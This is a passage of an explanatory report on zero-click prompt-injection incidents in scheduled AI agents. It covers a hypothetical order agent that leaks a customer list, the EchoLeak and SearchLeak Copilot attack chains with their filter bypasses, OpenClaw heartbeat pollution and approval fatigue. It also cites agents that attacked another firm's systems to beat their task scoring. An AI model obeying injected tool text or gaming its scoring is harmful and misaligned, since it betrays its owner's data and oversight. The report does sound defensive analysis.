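# Zero-click incidents in scheduled AI agents that act on tool outputs

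## How a scheduled agent runs

A scheduled AI agent is a program that starts work at a set time or when a message arrives, with nobody present, and uses a language model to choose actions and carry them out through software tools. Firms use such agents to sort support requests, investigate overnight alerts, review code and answer routine email. Because the agent reads text written by strangers and can also send messages, change records or spend money, that text can lead it into a harmful action. Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" if it needs no click or other step from the victim. A zero-click incident in a scheduled agent is a harmful action that the agent takes because of text one of its tools returned, and that no person chose or approved.

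The agent acts for an owner, the person or organisation whose permissions it uses. The owner writes the task once, as a standing instruction, and the agent starts every run from that instruction. An unattended run is one that starts and finishes without a person present.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each represented by a number) and generates more of them. To make an agent, a developer connects the model to an ordinary program and gives it a list of tools. Each tool is a function, such as one that reads a mailbox or sends an email, and is listed with its name, a description and the arguments it accepts. A tool call is a request by the model to run one of these functions with arguments it has chosen. The program, not the model, then runs the function and collects the result, which is called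 the tool output. OpenAI's guide for developers describes this output as either structured data or plain text.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents follow much the same steps:

1. The program assembles a prompt from its built-in instructions, the list of tools and the task.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, and the model generates a response.
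3. If the response contains a tool call, the program runs the tool and adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt.
4. The program sends the longer prompt back to the model, which responds again.
5. When a response contains no tool call, the program treats it as the final message and stops.

A single task can repeat this cycle hundreds of times. Anthropic gives a small example in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on its Claude models. Asked to fix failing tests, the model calls a tool to run them, reads the two relevant files, edits one and reruns the tests, and reports success. Each result goes back to the model automatically, so no person has to act between the request and the final report unless the developer has added an approval step.

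Everything the model can read at a given step is its context. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write the context at step $t$ as

$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1})$$

where $T_u$ is the user's task, $A_{1:t-1}$ the model's actions so far and $O_{1:t-1}$ the tool outputs so far. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on this context, $A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$. The new output $O_t$ then joins the history to form $H_{t+1}$. So a tool output bears on every later choice in the run, and not only on the one that comes straight after it.

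The owner's instruction may be lost during a long session. A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, and when a session nears that limit, Anthropic's SDK replaces the older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not be preserved, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the SDK adds to every request.

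### What starts a run

A trigger starts the loop in a scheduled agent, whereas a person's message starts it in a chat. The products on sale in late 2026 offer timers, heartbeats and outside events as triggers.

A timer starts the agent at fixed times, usually with a fresh context that contains little beyond the standing instruction. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* says paying users can repeat a task as often as once an hour. Anthropic sets the same limit for scheduled tasks in Claude Code, its coding agent, and runs them on its own servers, so they continue while the owner's laptop is closed. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom agents, allows shorter intervals, and Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* gives the example of a trigger that messages an agent every ten minutes. For its Azure SRE Agent, which looks after cloud systems, Microsoft describes a task that checks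 the health of a firm's applications at eight each morning and emails a summary. Levi (2026), in *Scheduled Agents Are Unattended Agents*, a post on a security vendor's blog, reports that Google's Gemini allows up to ten active scheduled actions per account. He also points out that anyone can launch a command-line agent from cron, the Unix scheduler, in which case the AI company gets no sign that the run was scheduled.

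A heartbeat periodically wakes an agent inside an existing conversation. In OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, the heartbeat fires every 30 minutes by default. OpenClaw's *Automation*, as it stood in August 2026, recommends the heartbeat for checking an inbox or a calendar and a timer for jobs that must run at an exact time. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar feature in the company's Hermes agent, which inserts a recurring instruction as an ordinary user message whenever the session is idle and the interval has passed. Unlike a timer, a heartbeat normally includes the whole earlier conversation in the agent's context, including tool outputs from hours before.

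An outside event can start the agent. ChatGPT can respond to a new Gmail message, a post in a Slack channel or activity on a GitHub pull request (a proposed change to a software project). ChatGPT limits each user's event-triggered tasks to a combined 30 runs an hour and 720 a day. Claude Code accepts GitHub events and authenticated web requests. Copilot Studio reacts to many events, including a new file in OneDrive, and OpenClaw reacts to incoming web requests and Gmail messages.

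With this kind of trigger, someone other than the owner may decide when the agent runs and may write part of the first text it reads. Vendors handle that text differently. Anthropic places any text that arrives with a web request inside a block labelled as untrusted, and tells the model not to follow instructions in it unless the owner's saved prompt says to. OpenClaw likewise wraps incoming event data in what it calls safety boundaries. Copilot Studio sends the event data to the agent as a message, and the agent's author can put instructions in that message too.

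### An ordinary run

A hypothetical six-person firm sells bicycle parts by email. A timer starts its agent every hour. The agent's standing instruction is to handle new orders in the orders mailbox by checking stock, updating the customer's record and replying. It has a mailbox reader, a stock lookup, a tool that can read and change customer records, and an email sender. ChatGPT pauses a scheduled task when an action needs approval, and other products have their own checks, but this firm has approved all four tools in advance. At 10:00, one order is waiting.

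1. The timer fires. The program assembles the context from its built-in instructions, the four tool descriptions and the standing instruction.
2. The model emits a call to the mailbox reader. The program runs it and adds the output: one email, from a repair shop that wants twelve brake cables.
3. The model emits a call to the stock lookup. The output gives forty cables in stock.
4. The model emits a call to the records tool, adding the order to the repair shop's record. The output confirms the change.
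5. The model emits a call to the email sender, with the repair shop's address and a short confirmation. The output reports that the message has gone.
6. The model writes that it has handled one order. This response contains no tool call, so the run ends.

The record update and the reply are consequential actions, meaning tool calls whose effects leave the agent or outlast the run. Nobody at the firm chose either action individually. The model determined the quantity, product and recipient from an email that nobody at the firm had read, which is the work the firm wanted to automate.

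### Instructions and data in one sequence

The trace shows the standing instruction and the customer's email on separate lines, but the model doesn't receive them that way. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that the program uses a chat template to convert the whole conversation into a single sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where each message starts and whether its role is system, user, assistant or tool. In the format that OpenAI publishes for its open-weight models, one token opens a message, a header names the role, a second token separates the header from the content, and a third closes the message. Only these markers distinguish the owner's instruction from a stranger's email, and the same internal mechanisms process both.

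Developers intend the roles to carry different authority. Bolin gives OpenAI's order of priority, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user and assistant. But a model has to learn to respect such an order, because the architecture doesn't enforce it the way an operating system stops one user from opening another's files.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examined how well models keep the roles apart. The researchers placed neutral web text inside different role markers and trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to recognise the marker. Because the writing style gave no clue to the role, the probes could learn only the markers' effect. When a text's style and marker disagreed, style dominated. The model internally treated text that imitated another role as having that role and its privileges, regardless of the marker. The text's position in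 the sequence, or a plain statement about who was speaking, could have a similar effect.

This weakness makes indirect prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone places instructions in content that the agent will read while working. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake et al., 2023) described it when developers were beginning to connect language models to search engines and email. The attacker needs only a way to put text where one of the agent's tools will read it, not access to the model, the program or the owner's account. If the agent reads a public mailbox, anyone who knows the address can do this by sending an email.

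The bicycle firm could not use an agent that ignored every request in a tool output, because customers' orders are such requests. He et al. give the example of a user who asks an agent to read a web page and write to Alice if the page is in English, and to Bob otherwise. The page's language should determine which of them gets the email, but nothing on the page should make the agent write to Carol. To tell these cases apart, the model must judge what the user meant to delegate, and a marker showing only that text came from a tool is not enough for that.

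### The same run with one more email

Suppose a second email reached the orders mailbox before 10:00. It looks like a routine enquiry, but one line proposes also sending the firm's customer list to an outside address. This line is a tool suggestion, which is text in a tool output or a tool's description that proposes a further action. If the attack succeeds, the trace reads as follows.

1. The timer fires, and the program assembles the same context as before.
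2. The model emits the same call to the mailbox reader. The output now holds two emails, the repair shop's order and the enquiry with the added line.
3. The model checks the stock of brake cables and finds forty.
4. It adds the order to the repair shop's record.
5. It sends the repair shop a confirmation.
6. The model emits a call to the records tool, asking for all customers. The program runs it, and the customer list enters the context.
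7. The model emits a call to the email sender, with the outside address as recipient and the customer list as the body. The program runs it, and the output reports that the message has gone.
8. The model writes that it has handled the orders in the mailbox. The response contains no tool call, so the run ends.

In the notation of He and colleagues, an altered output $O'_t$ produced an altered context $H'_{t+1}$, from which the same model generated its next actions. Every component worked as designed. The mailbox reader returned the mail accurately, and the program executed well-formed calls to tools that the firm had approved. A shorter tool list would not have prevented the leak, because the agent needs both the records tool and the email sender for ordinary orders. For this reason, He and colleagues consider attacks that reuse the task's own tools with different arguments generally harder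 to stop. The closing message also gives the firm no reason to suspect a problem.

The model could also have ignored the line, and how often that happens depends heavily on the model. Hofer and colleagues attacked agents in simulated office, banking, travel and chat settings, using a language model to write and refine the injected text. Their best method succeeded in 45.2% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and in roughly 5% against GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in 2025. Newer models will have different rates.

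Even an attack with a low success rate is a risk when the agent runs every hour. Levi observes that each scheduled run gives an attacker a fresh chance, at a time and place the attacker can predict. The bicycle firm's agent may read each email only once, but the sender can write again. If each message had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in twenty messages would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that ignores a line once will probably ignore a near copy of it. An attacker would therefore gain more by varying the text than by repeating it.

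## What counts as a zero-click agent incident

The leak of the bicycle firm's customer list is a clear case because nobody was at a keyboard when a stranger's line of text led to an email that no one at the firm wanted. Many of the attacks that security firms call zero-click are less clear, because the victim has just asked an assistant a question. The term comes from phone hacking, where it was less ambiguous.

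### From phones to AI assistants

A one-click attack on a phone requires the target to do something, typically open a malicious link. A zero-click attack infects the phone without any action by the target. Amnesty International defines both terms in its glossary of the surveillance industry and describes "zero-click" as the industry's marketing term.

Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's security research team Project Zero, trace the change through the products of NSO Group, a company that sells spyware to governments. In 2016 targets received text messages with links, and the attack worked only if they clicked. By 2021 NSO was offering exploits that needed no link. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, captured one used against a Saudi activist. It arrived through iMessage, Apple's messaging service, and the attacker needed only a phone number or an Apple username. The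 exploit used a flaw in how the phone processed certain image files before displaying a message. Apple fixed the flaw in September 2021.

Beer and Groß saw no way for a user to prevent such an attack, short of not using a device. On phones, then, "zero-click" meant both that the victim did nothing and that no amount of care would have helped. With AI assistants, the second can be true without the first. An employee who asks an assistant to find the holiday policy has done something, but nothing careless and nothing a security course would warn against.

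In early 2024, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi) applied the term "zero-click" to prompts that copy themselves from one AI email assistant to another. In June 2025, Adir Gruss, a co-founder of the security company Aim Security, told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that EchoLeak, which the company had found and named, was the equivalent for AI agents of the zero-click attack on phones.

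### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the email, files, Teams chats and other material that the employee can open, and adds relevant passages to the model's context. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation. An outsider who can't use a company's Copilot can still add text to the material it searches by emailing an employee.

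*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the original account of the attack, which began with an email containing instructions for Copilot. Microsoft had a classifier meant to stop such text before it reached the model. Aim's researchers got past it by wording the instructions as if they were for the human recipient and not mentioning AI.

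The email then had to turn up in a search. Many retrieval systems represent each passage of text as a point in a mathematical space, where passages with similar meanings are close together, and return the passages nearest to the question. A short email occupies one point, so few questions land near it. The researchers wrote a long email that a retrieval system would split into several passages, and gave each part a different workplace subject, such as staff onboarding or leave. They did not know how Copilot's retrieval worked, but in their tests it returned the email for questions on various topics, without the employee having to open the email.

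Once Copilot had retrieved the email, its context held the attacker's text beside the company's private data. Following the attacker's text, the model picked out the most sensitive information it could see and wrote it into a web address in its answer. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on the public reports, point out that Copilot could not send email on its own. The data had to leave through the display of the answer, and Microsoft had put obstacles there too:

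1. Microsoft removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. With this gap alone, the employee would still have had to click.
2. The researchers used the address of an image instead of an ordinary link. A browser requests an image as soon as it displays a page, so no click was necessary.
3. The page allowed images only from approved sites. One of these belonged to Microsoft Teams, and a service there would fetch any address it received. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

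The email also led Copilot not to cite it as a source for the answer. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, gave it 7.5. According to the public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft judged that an attacker could reach beyond the vulnerable component and alter some data, and NIST did not. Both entered "none" for user interaction.

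Aim discovered the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft tried a fix in April, found more problems in May and took five months in all, which Gruss considered very long. Reddy and Gujral date the working fix to May. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim and Microsoft disclosed the flaw publicly on June 11.

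No one is known to have used EchoLeak against a real target. Microsoft said that no customers were affected, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none" in the public record. Outsiders can do little to check this because Microsoft runs the service and holds its logs, and a victim would have noticed almost nothing.

Accounts differ on whether the victim had to do anything. Goldman's article says Copilot scans email in the background and acts on what it reads, which suggests that the attack could run with nobody there, but the technical accounts don't support this. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes the attack as starting when the victim asks Copilot about a subject in the email, and Reddy and Gujral assume a victim who uses Copilot at least occasionally. Ravia claims that the attack needed no *specific*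 behaviour, since a question on any of several ordinary subjects would do. An employee who never used Copilot was therefore safe from EchoLeak, whereas NSO's exploit required no action from the phone's owner.

Ravia also presents EchoLeak as the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application. Willison (2025), in a short commentary also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, is less impressed. He had already seen the basic attack, in which injected text makes a model put private data into a link, in a dozen products. The two views are compatible. By Ravia's account, earlier attacks needed the user to point the chatbot at the malicious content or could leak only limited data, and EchoLeak removed those limits while exploiting the same underlying weakness.

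### Three conditions

For a scheduled agent, a useful definition has to rule out the question as well as the click. An agent's action is zero-click if it meets three conditions:

1. No person started this run or asked for this task at the time.
2. No person approved the action.
3. Tool outputs specified the action, and the standing instruction did not.

The action becomes a zero-click incident when it causes harm. A flaw that would allow such an action is a vulnerability, and a researcher who exploits one on a test account has run a demonstration.

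"Person" here means the owner or somebody entitled to direct the agent. Otherwise a stranger whose email triggers a run would count as having started it, and the definition would exclude attacks such as those on Copilot Studio agents and the coding agent Cline, where a stranger's message triggered the agent. The definition includes "at the time" because the owner of a scheduled agent did ask for the work earlier. The bicycle firm told its agent to handle orders, but whoever wrote that instruction could not have known what the mailbox would contain on a given morning.

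If an employee gives an agent a long task in the evening and goes home, the agent's overnight actions are not zero-click, because a person requested the task. This distinction is partly a convention, since by midnight the agent is as unsupervised as one started by a timer. The practical difference is that the employee expects a result and will probably check it in the morning, whereas nobody may ever check the four-hundredth hourly run of an order-handling agent.

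Approval means a decision about one particular action, including its arguments. The bicycle firm had approved its email sender in advance, but not a message containing the customer list.

### Dependence and authorisation

No action in these incidents is literally based *only* on tool outputs, because the context always includes the task, $T_u$ in the notation of He and colleagues. In a scheduled agent, this task is the standing instruction. The instruction also contributes to the harm. The bicycle firm's agent, for example, read the hostile email while following the firm's instruction.

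Nor does an action become suspect because it depends on a tool output. Suppose the firm gives its agent an ordering tool and adds a line to the standing instruction: when fewer than twenty brake cables are left, order fifty from the usual supplier. The stock lookup returns twelve, and the agent places the order. If the lookup had returned forty, the agent would have ordered nothing. Write $O$ for the tool outputs in the run and $O'$ for the same outputs with forty in place of twelve. Leaving out the earlier actions for brevity, the order depends on the tool output in the sense that

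$$\pi(\text{order} \mid T_u, O) \neq \pi(\text{order} \mid T_u, O')$$

The agent is nevertheless doing exactly what the firm asked.

The difference between this order and the leaked customer list is authorisation. Let $P(T_u, O)$ stand for the set of actions that the standing instruction permits, given what the tools have returned. With twelve cables left, the set includes an order for fifty from the usual supplier. If an email proposes buying five hundred from another supplier, that purchase stays outside the set, whatever the model decides to do about it. An action $A_t$ can meet the condition on tool outputs only if it depends on $O$ and

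$$A_t \notin P(T_u, O)$$

These requirements are necessary but not sufficient. In a zero-click incident, a tool output must also propose the harmful action or supply the detail that makes it harmful. A stuck agent may instead exceed its authority on its own initiative, even though the error messages it read influenced what it tried. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found this kind of cause in a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems while looking for ways to beat the automated scoring of their own tasks.

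An investigator needs different evidence for dependence and for authorisation. Dependence is causal, so an investigator can test for it by changing a tool output and running the agent again. Authorisation requires interpretation, because the contents of $P$ depend on what the owner meant to delegate. An instruction to handle new orders plainly doesn't cover sending every customer's details to an outsider, but an instruction to do whatever customers ask would, if read literally. The owner surely didn't want that result, but an investigator would have little basis in the instruction for saying where the agent's authority ended. Incidents are therefore easier to recognise when owners write narrow instructions.

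### Cases near the boundary

The table applies the definition to a range of cases. All except EchoLeak and SearchLeak occur in runs that a timer started.

| Case | Nobody asked at the time | Nobody approved the action | Tool outputs specified the action | Zero-click action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent emails the customer list after reading a hostile email | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent reorders when stock is low, as instructed | Yes | Yes | No | No |
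| EchoLeak | No: an employee asked Copilot a question | Yes | Yes | No |
| SearchLeak | No: the victim clicked a link | Yes | No: the instructions were in the link | No |
| A person approves an injected action without reading it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A faulty tool returns a wrong next step and the agent follows it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A tool returns a false stock figure and the agent reorders, as instructed | Yes | Yes | No | No |
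| The agent breaks a rule on its own initiative to finish its task | Yes | Yes | No | No |

SearchLeak is a flaw in the enterprise version of Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) calls it a one-click attack. Copilot's search page accepts a query in its web address. An attacker could put instructions there instead of search terms and send the victim the link, which led to a genuine Microsoft site. After one click, Copilot followed the instructions, searched the victim's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image. A Microsoft safeguard turned such output into harmless plain text, but only once the answer was complete, and by then the browser had already requested the image. The page allowed requests to Microsoft's search engine Bing, so the image request went there, and Bing passed it on to the attacker's server.

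SearchLeak falls outside the definition because it involved a click and because the attacker's text reached the model as the user's own request, not in a tool's output. The victim had neither written nor read that text.

Severity scores are a poor guide to which attacks are zero-click. Microsoft's advisory on SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), gives a score of 6.5 and lists user interaction as required. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026), the National Vulnerability Database scored the same flaw at 7.5 and assessed it as needing no interaction. Anyone sorting flaws by the user interaction field could therefore classify a one-click attack as zero-click. Microsoft and NIST both entered "none" in that field for EchoLeak, although the victim had to ask a question.

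An approval that someone gives without reading the request is harder to classify, because the click happened but protected nobody. Adversa AI's *Top 10 zero-click attacks against AI agents* advises firms to treat any capability as unguarded if a consent prompt is its only protection. That is sound security advice, but using it to classify incidents would require knowing whether the person had read the request, and a log normally shows only that they clicked. It is more useful to record these cases separately, as failed approvals, because the remedy is different. A firm with no approval step may need to add one, whereas a firm whose staff approve everything needs fewer or clearer requests.

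Unlike a phone exploit, a zero-click incident in an agent doesn't need an attacker. Suppose the bicycle firm's records tool has a bug, and its error message recommends deleting a customer's record and creating it again. The agent does so, and the firm loses the customer's order history. Nobody requested or approved the deletion, and the standing instruction was only to update records. By choosing the tool, the firm accepted the ordinary recovery steps any owner would expect, such as retrying with the date in another format, but not the deletion of records. The log of such a run could look just like the log of an attack, because the text in a tool output doesn't show whether its author was hostile or careless.

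False information can do as much damage as a false instruction. If the stock lookup returns three cables when there are forty on the shelf, the agent will order fifty that the firm doesn't need. Even if an attacker altered the figure, the standing instruction specified the order, so this is an authorised action based on a wrong fact. A filter that searches tool outputs for instructions would miss the error, so the firm would have to check the figure.

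Whether an incident counts as zero-click depends on what the owner authorised, not on whether the text is phrased as a command. Suppose a supplier's email merely states that its bank account has changed, and the agent pays the next invoice into the new account. If the owner told the agent to pay the account on file, the payment was zero-click because the email supplied an unauthorised payee. If the owner told the agent to use whatever bank details a supplier gives, the owner had delegated that choice, and the fault lies in the instruction.

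### Looser uses and incident counts

Many writers use "zero-click" for a wider group of attacks. Adversa AI's August 2026 list applies the term whenever the victim takes no action outside their normal workflow, so a routine question to an assistant doesn't count as a click. The victim first asks for something in Adversa AI's accounts of EchoLeak, a similar flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise, and attacks on web browsers with built-in agents.

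The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports on attacks that the security firm Zenity presented in August 2025 as needing little or no user interaction. In one, the researchers planted text in the customer records of Salesforce Einstein, a sales assistant. When a sales representative asked for the latest cases, the agent replaced every customer's email address with one the attacker controlled. Nobody requested or approved that change, so the attack differs from a zero-click action only in that someone had started the run. Salesforce fixed the flaw in July 2025.

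The wider use of the term is reasonable because people can't protect themselves from these attacks by being careful, which is also what made zero-click exploits on phones so alarming. A firm deciding whether to spend money on staff training should know that. For estimating the risk from scheduled agents, however, the wider use groups together cases that differ in two ways. A person who has just asked a question is looking at the answer and may notice something odd. An attacker's opportunities also depend on how often people use the assistant, whereas a timer can trigger a scheduled agent all night.

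Incident counts also confuse flaws with harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents whose labels are AI-generated and do not represent its official views. OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) classes a flaw as an incident, although it notes that no exploitation had been confirmed. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) treats the harm as real on the grounds that attackers had exploited the flaw before Microsoft fixed it. But Microsoft's advisory lists SearchLeak as not exploited, and Varonis describes only its own demonstration. The AI Incident Database, which is also public, includes Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025), a report on a flaw that Microsoft had fixed before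 it became public.

A count that includes such entries measures how many flaws researchers have found and publicised, so it will rise as more of them look. It will also miss incidents caused by faulty tools. These involve no attacker, no researcher announces them, and a firm that loses some customer records because of a bad error message has little reason to tell anyone.

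## Standing permission in place of a human decision

The bicycle firm approved its agent's four tools once, when it set the agent up, and the agent has used that permission every hour since. In a zero-click incident, a standing permission like this, which lasts until someone withdraws it, takes the place of the click.

Standing permissions tend to accumulate. Levi describes a scheduled job that fails at two in the morning because it lacks a permission. The owner adds the permission, the failures stop, and nobody removes it. When a run eventually goes wrong, it has every permission the owner has ever added. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that people who use an agent interactively behave in much the same way. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter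 of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

### OpenClaw's heartbeat

With OpenClaw's heartbeat, a run can start, act and finish without the owner seeing any of it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, studied the version of 24 January 2026, which worked as follows:

1. A scheduler inside OpenClaw wakes the agent at a set interval.
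2. OpenClaw sends the model a heartbeat prompt, which the model processes like any other message from the owner.
3. The agent consults a short task file, HEARTBEAT.md, that lists what to check, such as an inbox or a project's bug reports.
4. The turn runs in the same session as the owner's conversation. Whatever the tools return joins the context from which the agent will later answer the owner.
5. The agent calls tools as it sees fit. The chat window shows neither the heartbeat prompt nor the calls and their results.
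6. If the agent concludes that nothing needs the owner's attention, it replies with a fixed acknowledgement. OpenClaw recognises this reply and doesn't deliver it. Only alerts reach the owner.

This design lets the model decide whether to message the owner. Few people want a message every half hour saying that nothing has happened, and an agent with access to the conversation can better judge what matters to its owner. But by the time the model decides, its context may contain a stranger's text. If an email led the agent to forward a file and then conclude that there was nothing to report, the owner would see no message in the chat.

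Zhang and colleagues call the heartbeat a "zero-click-like" attack surface because the owner doesn't have to open a message or ask about it. Their experiments tested whether text the agent reads during a heartbeat distorts its later answers, not whether that text causes an immediate harmful action.

OpenClaw's developers have since changed several parts of the mechanism. In February 2026 someone proposed removing the empty acknowledgements from the session's record, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this would leave the shared context in place. *Heartbeat* (George Zhang, 2026), a code change dated 14 March, added an option to start each heartbeat in a fresh session. The stated reason was cost, because a heartbeat that carries the whole conversation uses about 100,000 tokens and a fresh one uses 2,000 to 5,000. A fresh session also keeps hostile text out of the owner's later conversation,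 but it does not limit the tools the agent can use during the heartbeat.

That option was still off by default in October 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*. By then a private checklist in a database had replaced the task file. The agent could rewrite that checklist during a heartbeat, so one run could alter the instructions for the next. The default prompt had become narrower and told the agent not to revive old tasks from earlier chats. OpenClaw now recommends a separate scheduled job for each recurring check. The chat history still hides heartbeat prompts and empty acknowledgements, but the underlying record can keep them for an audit.

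### When a call needs approval and nobody is there

Some products let an owner require approval for certain tool calls. In an unattended run, nobody will answer the request for hours, so the program has to refuse the call, wait, or rely on a permission the owner gave earlier. Several products now also let a second model decide.

| Product | What happens to the call | What the owner can grant in advance |
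|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw (shell commands) | Runs without a prompt by default; if the owner has turned prompts on and nobody answers, OpenClaw refuses the call by default | A lasting grant for one exact command |
| Claude Code, cloud tasks | A classifier allows or blocks most calls; some wait for an answer | Access to connected services, all included by default |
| Claude Code, tasks on the owner's computer | The run stalls until the owner answers | "Always allow" for later runs of the task |
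| Azure SRE Agent | Depends on the run mode: the agent acts alone or needs approval | A run mode without approval |

OpenClaw's default is the most permissive of these. According to *Exec approvals*, as it stood in November 2026, commands on the owner's machine need no approval unless the owner tightens the settings. OpenClaw had described the same default in May. An owner who turns prompts on can answer a scheduled job's request with "allow-always", which, according to *Approvals*, creates a standing grant for that job and that exact command. The grant lasts until the owner revokes it, the job is edited, or it reaches an expiry date set by the owner.

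Anthropic has moved in the other direction. *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) launched cloud tasks in April as automations that the owner configures once, and Anthropic at first described them as having no approval prompts during a run. By November, Anthropic had put a classifier where those prompts would have been. If the classifier blocks a run repeatedly (three times in a row or twenty times in a session, by the thresholds Anthropic gave in August), the run stops and a prompt waits for the owner. Anthropic also tells the model that the saved instruction can't count as consent to any particular action during the run, because it shows only that an authorised person stored the text beforehand.

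Refusing and waiting both prevent the harmful action that night, but they also leave the job undone, which gives the owner a reason to grant the permission permanently. For tasks on the owner's own computer, Anthropic recommends running the task once by hand, watching for prompts and choosing "always allow" for each one, so that later runs skip most of them. An owner who follows this advice makes these decisions while watching one ordinary run.

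OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* describes an optional second model that can allow a single low-risk command outside the approved list and passes anything doubtful to a person. If no person can answer, OpenClaw applies the fallback the owner chose in advance, so a standing setting still takes the place of a human decision.

### Would a person have stopped it?

The obvious remedy is to have a person approve every consequential action. That would have prevented the bicycle firm's leak if four things were true:

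1. The program asks a person before the agent acts.
2. The request shows the facts that make the action wrong.
3. The person reads the request and understands it.
4. The person refuses.

Let $a$, $f$, $u$ and $r$ be the probabilities of these steps, each given that the earlier ones happened. Approval then stops the harmful action with probability $a \cdot f \cdot u \cdot r$. As an illustration, if each were 80%, approval would stop the action about 41% of the time.

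In an unattended run, the agent often never asks a person for approval. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, scheduled jobs and similar systems "have no one to ask", and approval exists only where a developer has built it. Even then, choosing "always allow" once removes the later requests it covers.

Even when a request reaches a person, it may omit the fact that should decide whether to approve it. The weakest approvals cover a tool by name. When an OpenClaw agent runs on OpenAI's Codex, the owner can permanently approve a tool from an outside service, and OpenClaw's documentation says this approval covers the tool "with any arguments". Such an approval for the bicycle firm's email sender would cover both the repair shop's confirmation and the stolen customer list. OpenClaw's approvals for shell commands are much narrower, since they cover a command only when it runs with the same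 arguments and in the same folder as when the owner approved it.

But even an exact request doesn't show where its arguments came from. When the owner is asked to approve a payment based on the supplier's email about a changed bank account, they see the right name, a plausible amount and an account number that nobody knows by heart. They can't tell from the request that the number came from that email and not from the supplier's record. OpenClaw's reviewing model has the same limitation, because it receives the command, its arguments, the folder and some technical details, but not the text that the agent had read before choosing the command. Anthropic's classifier has more information, because Anthropic also scans tool outputs for suspicious instructions and checks actions against what the user wanted.

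### Approval fatigue

People who must repeatedly click "approve" also gradually pay less attention to what they are approving, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue." In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber read an earlier Anthropic figure, 93%, as an admission that human oversight was not working.

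These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because most requests are for harmless commands and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. A better test is to show people a dangerous request and count the refusals. Anthropic paid for such a test, in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

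In total, 143 testers (13.6%) refused a dangerous command, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results while arguing for its classifier over manual approval, and the testers weren't risking their own work. Staff protecting their own firm's customer records might do better. The decline over a session is harder to explain by low stakes, unless the testers who reached fifty prompts were less careful from the start. The commands were also plainly dangerous, and someone who misses those is unlikely to notice a payment with the wrong account number.

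Even when a person reads and understands the request, the prompt can make refusing less convenient than allowing. OpenClaw's prompts can offer "allow-once", "allow-always" and "deny", so the owner can grant lasting permission but can refuse only the current request. If the hostile email stays in the mailbox, the agent may ask again an hour later. To refuse permanently, the owner has to leave the prompt and write a rule. Anthropic supports such rules with "hard denies", for actions that the classifier must never approve.

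### Approval for rare, high-stakes actions

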